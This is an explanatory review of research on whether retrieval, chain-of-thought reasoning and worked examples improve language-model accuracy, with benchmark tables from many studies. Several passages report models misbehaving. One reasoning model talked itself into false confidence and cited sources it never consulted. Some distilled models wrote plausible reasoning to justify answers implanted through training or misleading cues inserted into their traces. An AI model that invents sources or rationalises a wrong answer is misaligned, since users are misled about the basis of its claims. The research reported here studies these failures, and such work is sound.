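It is hard to know whether a model lacked the facts that an older benchmark tests. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with film and sports questions from March 2024. Without retrieval, Qwen2-72B, whose training data end in June 2023, answered 24% of the film questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters but training data up to mid-2024, answered 44%. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, the figures were 4% and 27%. Newer training data is the obvious explanation, but Qwen3 can also reason before it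 answers, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The researchers built their own benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv after the models' stated training cutoffs. Software turned the papers into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact about two entities. A language model then wrote questions from paths through the graph and their supporting text. The benchmark has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, governance and policy, and bioinformatics. Another model judged the answers, and each score is an average over five runs. These are the accuracies on the artificial intelligence questions, in percent.

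| Question type | Qwen2.5-72B: direct | Chain of thought | Retrieval | DeepSeek V3.2: direct | Chain of thought | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact | 21 | 25 | 54 | 31 | 30 | 48 |
| One fact with a condition | 20 | 29 | 68 | 39 | 35 | 68 |
| Several steps | 16 | 26 | 42 | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Several steps, difficult | 18 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 27 |
| Counterfactual | 68 | 87 | 49 | 78 | 69 | 16 |
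| Open-ended | 46 | 51 | 85 | 60 | 52 | 71 |
| All | 27 | 35 | 50 | 38 | 37 | 44 |

For questions about one fact, chain of thought added 4 points for Qwen and nothing for DeepSeek, while retrieval added 32 and 18 points. The limit on guessing predicts this pattern, but the limit is clearly above zero, because the models answered 20–40% of single-fact questions without any papers. Recent papers also repeat older facts, so a late posting date does not guarantee that everything in a paper was new to the model.

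Retrieval's advantage shrank as the questions needed more steps. For the difficult questions, Lin and colleagues chose paths through entities with many links, where a search can follow many plausible but wrong links. On these questions, DeepSeek scored 27% with retrieval and 26% with chain of thought. On the difficult bioinformatics questions, retrieval lowered DeepSeek's score from 26% to 20%.

Counterfactual questions change a method, dataset or condition from a paper and ask how the result would differ. No passage is likely to contain the answer, since the authors did not run that experiment. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on these questions from 78% to 16%. The researchers read answers from a related condition, which supplied graph facts instead of passages, and found cautious replies such as "I don't know". The same caution may explain the drop with passages. On the governance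 questions, retrieval appeared to lower DeepSeek's overall accuracy slightly, from 43.6% to 41.8%, but 18% of those questions were counterfactual. On the other 82%, retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 48%.

Chain of thought lowered DeepSeek's overall accuracy in all three fields, by 0.1 points in bioinformatics (well within the variation between runs), 1.1 in artificial intelligence and 4.1 in governance. About two thirds of the fall in governance came from counterfactual questions, on which accuracy dropped from 86% to 70%. Lin and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning helps with counterfactuals. Their results for Qwen2.5-72B fit that conclusion, but chain of thought lowered the counterfactual accuracy of DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 8B in every field. The paper does not explain this difference between models.

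The best results came from methods that search the knowledge graph and the text over several steps. With DeepSeek, the EvoReasoner method scored 76% on the artificial intelligence questions and 62% on the difficult multi-step ones. Several of the same researchers developed EvoReasoner, and the questions follow paths through the graph it searches, so its lead may be smaller on questions from another source. When the prompt listed the facts directly linked to the question's subject without selecting the useful ones, DeepSeek scored 28%, 10 points lower than when it answered directly.

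### Two medical examinations

Medical examination questions test established knowledge, so a strong model may gain little from looking it up. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 449 multiple-choice questions with and without retrieval. Each search covered 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, and returned up to 15 chunks of at most 500 tokens. The last column below shows how much the number of wrong answers fell with retrieval, calculated from the reported accuracies.

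| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Fewer errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |

Weak models had more room to improve, and they gained the most. Starting scores do not explain all the differences, however, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet started above Mistral Large 2 and still gained more than twice as many points. The models did not all receive the same passages, because each one rewrote the questions into its own search queries. Tarabanis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect better queries rather than better use of the evidence.

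Besides supplying facts, retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by removing its tendency to choose option A regardless of the question. DeepSeek R1's gain was too small to be statistically significant. As a reasoning model, R1 could work through a question before responding, whereas conventional models could not, because the prompt asked for the answer letter before any explanation. R1's high baseline may therefore reflect reasoning as well as knowledge.

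Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, tested Llama-3-8B on 350 questions from a review book, varying only the retrieval from *Miller's Anesthesia*, a standard textbook. The best of 36 configurations raised accuracy from 50.29% to 56.57%, or 22 more correct answers. Because it was picked by its score on those same questions, its gain probably overstates what a user should expect. Most of the other configurations gained between 2 and 5 points, and most comparisons with the baseline were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Another version, which gained at most 4.9 points, had the model first judge whether the passages were relevant and ignore them if not, which ought to limit the damage from a failed search.

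Scores rose more when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the textbook with the review book's own explanations of the answers. In three samples of 100 questions, Llama-3-8B scored 49% without context and 70% when a search chose from 263 explanations. Qwen2.5-72B scored 72% without context, 86% with the search and 92% when the researchers put the right explanation straight into the prompt. These gains are larger partly because an explanation written for a question usually contains the answer and the reasoning behind it, as well as relevant facts.

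The researchers also examined 24 cases in which the reasoning model Qwen3-32B answered correctly when the prompt contained the right explanation but failed when it relied on search. The search missed the key evidence in 19 of these cases and found only partly relevant text in four. In the remaining case, the model had related evidence but failed to use it properly.

### Systems that alternate search and reasoning

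The film question needs a second search that includes Mayron's name, which a system can run only once it has the name. IRCoT, an early method for this proposed by Trivedi and colleagues in 2022, has the model write a sentence of reasoning, uses that sentence as the next search query, adds the results to the prompt and asks for another sentence. In ReAct, from the same year, the model writes a thought, then an action such as a search, and reads the result before its next thought. Both systems rely on prompting. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) reports that such methods often need high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers.

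Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained the model to search instead. Their system works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the question. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers.
2. A program pauses the model, runs the query and inserts the top results into the text.
3. The model reasons about the results, then either searches again or writes an answer.
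4. The process ends with an answer or at a fixed limit on the number of actions.

During training, the model attempts many questions and earns a reward only when its final answer exactly matches the reference. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that earned rewards. The training step skips the inserted passages, so the model learns only from words it wrote. Across seven question sets, Jin and colleagues report average improvements of 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20% for Qwen2.5-3B over RAG baselines. These figures are relative, so a rise from 30% to 42% accuracy would count as a 40% improvement.

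Later systems keep this loop but change the training. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) follows each round of reinforcement learning with a round in which the model learns from its own successes. The program picks a successful attempt that used few searches and gives its queries to a copy of the model. It then trains the original to match the copy's predictions without seeing those queries. With Qwen2.5-7B, Search-E1 averaged 48.2% exact match on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.8% for the better version of Search-R1. On MuSiQue, the best version of Search-E1 reached 23.6% and the best version of Search-R1 17.3%. Other 2026 systems came close, including IG-Search, which averaged 47.9%. Most of the competing figures come from earlier reports with their own search limits, so small differences mean little.

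These gains cannot be divided neatly between retrieval and reasoning. In Search-R1, the reasoning produces the queries, so removing it changes which passages are retrieved, whereas a two-by-two experiment can remove the reasoning and keep the passages. Training also complicates the comparison. Jin and colleagues included a useful baseline model trained by reinforcement learning without search, but its parameters differ from those of the model that learned to search.

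A test by Liang and colleagues shows how closely a model's searches, the passages it finds and its answers depend on each other. They changed the training so that the copy saw a whole successful attempt, with its passages and answer, instead of only the queries. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average exact match fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. The number of searches per question also fell, from 2.12 to 1.38, and a smaller share of the searches returned the correct answer. To isolate the effect of the evidence, researchers could take the passages that a trained model had collected and give them to an untrained model in a single prompt.

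In CheckRLM, after each paragraph of QwQ's reasoning, a second model lists the factual claims, searches for each one and corrects those that the results contradict. QwQ then continues from the corrected text. On the film question, QwQ first suggested another wrong director, David Zucker, and the second model replaced the name with Mayron's. QwQ then gave the wrong birth date for Mayron, which the second model corrected after a new search. On MuSiQue, F1 was 39.6 with checks during the reasoning and 31.5 with a check at the end. CheckRLM averaged 45.4 with a 70-billion-parameter checker and 37.8 with an 8-billion-parameter one, so part of its advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from the help of a larger model.

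Repeated searching can do worse than a single search. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, ReAct, which alternates between search and reasoning, averaged 28.4 with QwQ, compared with 31.6 for one retrieval step. Most of the shortfall is in exact match, where ReAct averaged 5.0 points lower. On F1 it was 1.3 points lower, and on MuSiQue it was 3.0 points higher, so some of its answers may have been right but worded differently from the reference answers. Xu and colleagues argue that older methods of this kind do not suit models with long chains of thought. Search-o1, which also alternates between search and reasoning but condenses what it finds before adding it to the trace, averaged 41.5 with the same model.

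### Retrieval under a fixed token budget

Alternating systems also use more tokens, which makes them more expensive to run. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems under 14 spending limits. The questions concerned tables and text from financial reports, and each needed at least two calculations. Both systems used GPT-5.4 mini and the same search program. The simple system searched once and called the model once for an answer. The structured system planned its queries, searched, drafted an answer, and used fixed rules to check the draft's sources, units and arithmetic. With a large enough budget, it could also write further drafts and repair failed ones. Because input tokens are cheaper, each one counted as 0.17 of an output token.

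| Budget in output-equivalent tokens | Simple system | Structured system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the structured system usually used so many on the plan that it had too few left for an answer. At 1,500 it had enough for both and outperformed the simple system. Of the 1,000 questions, 78 were answered correctly only by the structured system and 44 only by the simple one, which gives a McNemar statistic of 9.5. The exact limit at which the structured system overtakes the simple one depends on prompt length and planner design, so it will differ for other systems.

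At budgets of 1,500 tokens or more, the structured system led the simple one by 3 to 5 points. The simple system gained much more than that from a larger budget, rising from 18% to about 40%. It always made a single call and could write at most 256 tokens, so the larger budget only gave it more retrieved evidence.

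## Reasoning steps without new information

A model can have all the information it needs to answer a question and still get the answer wrong. It may be unable to do a long calculation in a single step, or it may fail to recall a stored fact. Written steps can help with both problems, but in different ways.

### What the steps add

How many keystrokes does it take to type the numbers from 1 to 500? Wei and colleagues used this question in a demonstration. There are 9 numbers with one digit, 90 with two and 401 with three, so the answer is

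$$9\times 1+90\times 2+401\times 3=9+180+1203=1392$$

The working splits a hard question into three easy ones and a sum. It also stores partial results, so once the model has written 180, it can read that number from its context while it works on the three-digit numbers.

The steps also give the model more computation before it answers. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models with 28 to 64 layers. If the first token has to be part of the answer, the counting, multiplying and adding must all fit into one pass through the stack. Each reasoning token adds another pass, which can build on the earlier ones.

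Some theory supports this account. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that models of this kind cannot complete certain long chains of dependent steps in a single pass, and that writing the steps out makes such tasks far easier. But Kurtulush calculates that, for the three tested models, the impossibility result applies only to prompts of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The result therefore can't be used to predict scores on real benchmarks.

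### The 2022 result

Wei and colleagues found that worked demonstrations raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. On problems with a single operation, the same model scored 94.1% with or without the demonstrations. The smaller PaLM 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

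Three variations tested why the steps helped:

- **Dots.** The model wrote a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. It did about as well as with standard demonstrations, so extra tokens alone were not enough.
- **Working after the answer.** This also made little difference. If the demonstrations had helped only by activating relevant knowledge, the order should not have mattered.
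- **Equation only.** This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K.

A model that writes only an equation can miss a step that it gets right in sentences. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation alone, Google's LaMDA 137B wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it also miscalculated, since the equation equals 9, which happens to be the correct total. When it wrote sentences, the model worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and reached 9 by correct reasoning.

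### Mathematics and everything else

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

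"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, in which chain of thought helped mainly with math and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that includes both mathematical and non-mathematical questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though each question has several steps.

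Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. For GSM8K, models first wrote a Python program as a plan. They then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Having a plan often accounted for only a minor part of the gain. Working through the plan helped more, and using the interpreter usually worked best. This suggests that much of the benefit in mathematics comes from storing and updating partial results, which ordinary software does more reliably.

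Kurtulush repeated the comparison in 2026 with non-reasoning models and a stricter limit on direct answers. The limit was 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the accuracies of two of the models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: direct | Chain of thought | Qwen2.5-32B: direct | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 73.6 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
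| MATH | 4.7 | 63.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.2 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |

Direct accuracy also fell as problems needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with chain of thought stayed roughly level. The small gains on the last two benchmarks are harder to interpret because, as Kurtulush notes, the models may have seen those questions in training and could have answered them from memory, whatever they were meant to require.

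### When the baseline already contains reasoning

Newer models often write out steps even when the prompt forbids it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step.

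The choice of baseline can change the measured gain several times over. On 398 competition problems, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. If long requested answers are about as accurate as chain of thought, and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

$$G_{\text{requested}}\approx(1-w)\,G_{\text{forced}}$$

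where $w$ is the share of requested answers that are long. Qwen4-Max had a $w$ of 0.79, which predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer, so the others may understate the gain from chain of thought. The choice of baseline can also change which of two models gains more. It did so for 18–21% of model pairs on each benchmark, including HotpotQA, where the median gain was only 0.7 points.

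Turning thinking off does not reliably stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a judge found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave to mathematics and science questions with thinking off. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer have an off setting.

An instruction to reason may be redundant if the model reasons anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that it may even conflict with the model's usual way of reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't help with every symbolic task. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, found that Gemma4-31B performed almost the same with thinking on or off on four tasks the model had nearly mastered. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes.

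### Recalling a single fact

The 2024 results suggested that reasoning helps little with factual questions, but later tests on reasoning models found sizable gains, even on questions that require no intermediate steps.

Calderon and colleagues studied facts that models had stored but could not reliably produce when they answered directly. Turning on thinking recovered 40–65% of these facts in reasoning models, compared with 5–20% of the facts that the models had apparently not stored. This gap suggests that thinking does not work mainly by lucky guessing.

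The gains in points were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. But the rare facts also left more room for improvement, and thinking removed a smaller share of the failures on them, about 55% compared with 73% on popular facts.

Models also struggle with questions that reverse the order in which the source text presents a fact. A model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 gained 19 points from thinking on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize answers they could not produce. This may be one reason chain of thought had seemed to help so little on knowledge tests, many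 of which are multiple-choice.

### "Thinking to Recall"

Gekhman and colleagues investigated how reasoning helps with recall. They compared Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

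$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%. A user who sees only one answer cares about pass@1. Higher values of $k$ show whether the model can reach the answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labeled in SimpleQA-Verified as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not benefit more than the rest, but there were few of them, so the estimates are imprecise.

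The researchers then tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One was that the extra tokens help by allowing more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it matched the original length, and had the model answer again.

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified, pass@1 | EntityQuestions, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
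| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a separate analysis that dropped 2–4% of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but for a single answer, most of the gain seems to remain when the trace contains nothing useful. Some of that gain could come from turning reasoning on, if training has made the model better at answering in that mode. A trace with just one "Let me think." controls for this, and it did worse than a trace that repeats the phrase, so the added length did help.

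On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose with meaningless traces of up to 2,048 tokens and fell beyond that. No trace length matched ordinary reasoning across the full range of $k$. The result differs from that of the 2022 dots test, but that test used arithmetic problems, much shorter filler, and models not trained in long reasoning.

The other explanation was factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers tested it in four steps:

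1. A language model extracted the facts stated in each reasoning trace.
2. It removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. It removed statements that gave away the correct answer or the answer that the model had chosen.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the question again with the remaining facts, either as added context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on.

In both versions, the facts worked much better than meaningless text of the same length. They recovered most of the gain in pass@k with reasoning off, and with reasoning on they matched ordinary reasoning on EntityQuestions while using far fewer tokens. The advantage shrank but remained when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. A list of true but unrelated facts would have been a stricter control, since meaningless text differs from the extracted facts in more than relevance.

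In one example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers removed the statement about the tenth king and supplied the other facts with reasoning off, the model still answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. The example involves more than recall, though, because a numbered list of nine kings also gives the model its place in the sequence.

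### Invented facts and longer reasoning

The facts a model recalls can be wrong, and the errors are then in its context when it answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

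Hard questions could explain part of this gap by producing both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces within each question, plotting the success rate of those with a false fact against that of clean traces. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope below 1 is consistent with false facts doing harm, but random variation could also produce one. Some questions may have only ten clean traces, and if those did well by luck, the traces with a false fact will tend to do less well. The researchers also didn't insert the false facts themselves, so the size of the harm remains uncertain.

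Choosing only traces with correct facts would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This method needs a web search to check the facts, so the improvement does not come from reasoning alone.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent support for a guess. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models more time to think about factual questions, and most did not become consistently more accurate. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning became more than eight times as long. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of that year, and cited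 a CV and a website that it could not have consulted.

These findings are compatible with the gains from turning reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both improved by more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but not when it then doubled to 2,048. A moderate amount of reasoning can recover a stored fact, but further reasoning mostly leads the model to attempt more questions that it would do better to decline.

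### "Reasoning or Retrieval?"

If a model can recall an answer directly, the reasoning in its trace may not have produced that answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by interfering with the trace and with the model's memory, which they call "retrieval". They used 11 open reasoning models and multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly.

To interfere with the reasoning, the researchers added a misleading cue, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", to the model's own trace and had the model continue from there. To interfere with memory, they trained the model to associate the question with a wrong answer, the one it had ranked most likely after its original answer. They then counted how often the final answer matched the cue or the implanted answer.

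Both methods changed some answers in every setting. They were most effective together when the cue and the memory supported the same wrong answer. When these supported different answers, some responses followed the cue and others the memory. Three factors made a difference:

- **Subject.** Models resisted both kinds of interference best in mathematics and logic.
- **Size.** Larger models resisted both better than smaller ones.
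- **Training.** Models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning resisted both better than distilled models, which had learned from the traces of a stronger model.

The distilled models were also more likely to write a trace that justified the implanted answer. One model originally answered correctly that the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After the memory training, it wrote several paragraphs of plausible reasoning for the intermembrane space. A trace can therefore look like a derivation even when the answer came from memory.

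The comparison between kinds of training involves different model families, but a further experiment trained three versions of a single distilled model, R1-Llama-8B. One was trained further on correct answers alone, another with reinforcement learning, and the third with FARL, which combines reinforcement learning with training to forget memorized answers. FARL is based on the idea that a model can earn the reward by remembering an answer, and so has less need to learn to reason. In this test, the cue and the memory supported different wrong answers.

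| Version | Followed the cue | Followed the memory | Followed neither | Accuracy in mathematics and logic | Accuracy in other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Trained on answers | 39.2% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 47.9% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

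Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more dominant, but the figures support this only indirectly. Reinforcement learning reduced both kinds of error by about the same proportion, leaving the balance between cue and memory unchanged. The share of answers that followed neither grew. Many of these probably followed the original trace, which was still in the context before the cue, and if so, reasoning did dominate in those cases. But the correct answer may also have remained in the model's memory despite the training. In addition, whether a model follows an expert's supposed opinion is a poor test of whether it follows an argument.

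Experiments on the internals of R1-Llama-8B provide more direct evidence. The researchers identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activity best predicted whether the implanted memory would determine the model's answer. Replacing the activity of the top 5% with values from the unaltered model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. These heads evidently influence which answer the model gives, at least for this model on mathematics and logic questions.

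### Telling recall from inference

A gain from reasoning on factual questions therefore doesn't show that the questions required inference. The number of steps in a question is also a poor predictor of how much reasoning helps. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified, where most questions have one step, while the models that Ariel and colleagues tested gained a median of 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't show which benchmark needs more reasoning.

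A two-by-two experiment can better identify why reasoning helps if its retrieval condition supplies all the facts a question needs. The model then has no missing facts to recall, so any remaining gain from reasoning points to inference or more careful reading of the supplied text.

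## Similar examples and worked solutions in the prompt

A solved example can give a model useful facts, a method to imitate and a format for its answer. Testing similar and random examples, both with and without rationales, would help to separate these effects, but few experiments do this.

### Choosing examples by similarity

Many systems pick demonstrations the way RAG picks passages, by nearest-neighbor selection. A program compares the new question's embedding with those of solved problems and puts the $k$ closest problems into the prompt. For the question about Assassin's Creed Unity, the nearest neighbor would probably be the one about Assassin's Creed Syndicate. Random selection might return the one about Super Mario Odyssey, or a question about currencies.

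The program usually compares only the questions (sometimes with their answer options), so it can miss similarities in the solutions. A problem about filling a tank and one about painting a fence may need the same equation, yet their embeddings could be far apart. Problems can also look almost identical but need different methods, as may happen with two problems about the digits 1 to 8.

### Medprompt

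*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used nearest-neighbor selection in Medprompt, a method for improving GPT-4's answers to medical examination questions without further training. GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question in a training set, and Medprompt stored only the chains that led to correct answers. For each new question, Medprompt retrieved the five nearest training questions with their chains of thought. GPT-4 then reasoned and answered five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Medprompt chose the most common answer, a way of combining answers called ensembling.

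The researchers added the components one at a time and measured accuracy on MedQA.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Random examples with rationales | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Similar examples with rationales | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| The same with an ensemble | 90.2% | 1.8 |

Rationales seem to add three times as much accuracy as similarity, but this comparison adds the components one at a time, and Nori and colleagues warn that the order matters. They describe no test of similar examples without rationales. Let $x$ be the accuracy in that condition. If similarity came first, it would add $x-83.9$ points and rationales would add $88.4-x$. The order would make no difference if $x$ were 85.0, but if $x$ were 86.5, similarity would add 2.6 points and rationales 1.9, reversing the ranking. Averaged over both orders,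 rationales would still add more unless $x$ was at least 87.3.

The 1.1-point gain from similarity is also only about 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. It would be significant under McNemar's test only if there were no more than about 50 questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. The baseline is uncertain too. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples, 2.5 points less than with the random examples here.

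The 3.4-point gain from rationales combines two changes, because GPT-4 both read worked solutions and wrote out its own reasoning before answering. With five fixed examples and no ensemble, GPT-4 scored higher with rationales it had written itself (86.9%) than with rationales by clinical experts (83.8%). The expert rationales did no better than random examples without rationales (83.9%), although the two tests used different examples. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's longer and more detailed rationales may suit its own strengths and weaknesses better.

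### All four combinations

A later experiment, in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025), comes closer to a full two-by-two design. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote more than 500,000 traces for medical questions in English, Italian and Spanish. For each question, it received the correct answer in advance, along with the answer options and related text from Wikipedia, so the traces contain retrieved facts as well as reasoning.

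The researchers then gave other models two solved examples similar to each test question, with or without the traces. Adding the traces raised accuracy by a reported average of 5.8 points. That figure matches the average over all 11 models in the table, including GPT-4o, which gained only 0.5 points. The ten open models gained an average of 6.4. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, has the same baseline scores on MedQA as on MedMCQA, another examination, in all three languages. This looks like a copying error, but the other nine still gained an average of 6.2.

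To separate the effect of reasoning from that of similarity, the researchers repeated the test with random examples on nine of the open models. Traces added 4.7 points on MedQA and 2.5 on MedExpQA, an examination that was not a source of examples. These gains have a different baseline from the earlier ones. It is evidently random examples without traces, the condition missing from Medprompt, because subtracting the MedQA gains from the accuracies in the paper's appendix gives scores mostly lower than those for similar examples without traces. These are the resulting MedQA averages for the nine models across the three languages.

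| | Without traces | With traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random examples | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Similar examples | 55.5% | 63.1% |

Traces add about 5 points to random examples and 8 to similar ones. Similarity adds about 3 points without traces and 6 with them, so the interaction is about +3 points. Ferrazzi and colleagues use the gain with random examples to estimate the contribution of reasoning. The remaining 3 or so points of the 8-point gain are only part of the effect of similarity, because similar examples also add about 3 points without traces.

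A likely reason for the positive interaction is that traces for similar questions contain facts needed to answer the test question, as Ferrazzi and colleagues point out. The results on MedExpQA fit this explanation. All the examples came from MedQA and MedMCQA, so even the nearest one may have had little to do with a MedExpQA question. Adding traces to similar examples improved the same nine models' scores by only about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for random examples. This comparison is rough because the test with random examples used a smaller part of MedExpQA.

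The two prompts also gave different instructions. The prompt without traces told the model not to provide any reasoning, while the one with traces told it to reason step by step. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to the traces, but some or all of it could come from letting the model reason. This problem does not affect the 6-point difference between random and similar examples with traces, since both conditions used the same instructions.

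### Knowledge and reasoning in the traces

In another test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the examples instead of putting them in its prompt. Averaged over the three examinations and three languages, accuracy was 51.6% after training on questions and answers alone. It rose to 54.3% with reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written without Wikipedia, and to 56.7% with traces based on Wikipedia. Training on all three languages together raised it to 57.6%. The researchers attribute a gain of 3.3 points to Wikipedia, but that figure includes the gain from multilingual training. Wikipedia alone added 2.4 points, about the same as the 2.7 points added by the reasoning traces.

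The gains differed by examination. On MedQA, traces without Wikipedia added 5.0 points and the Wikipedia text added another 1.0. On MedMCQA, traces without Wikipedia added nothing and the Wikipedia text added 3.0 points. Perhaps MedMCQA questions depend more directly on facts, but the study trained only one model this way, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

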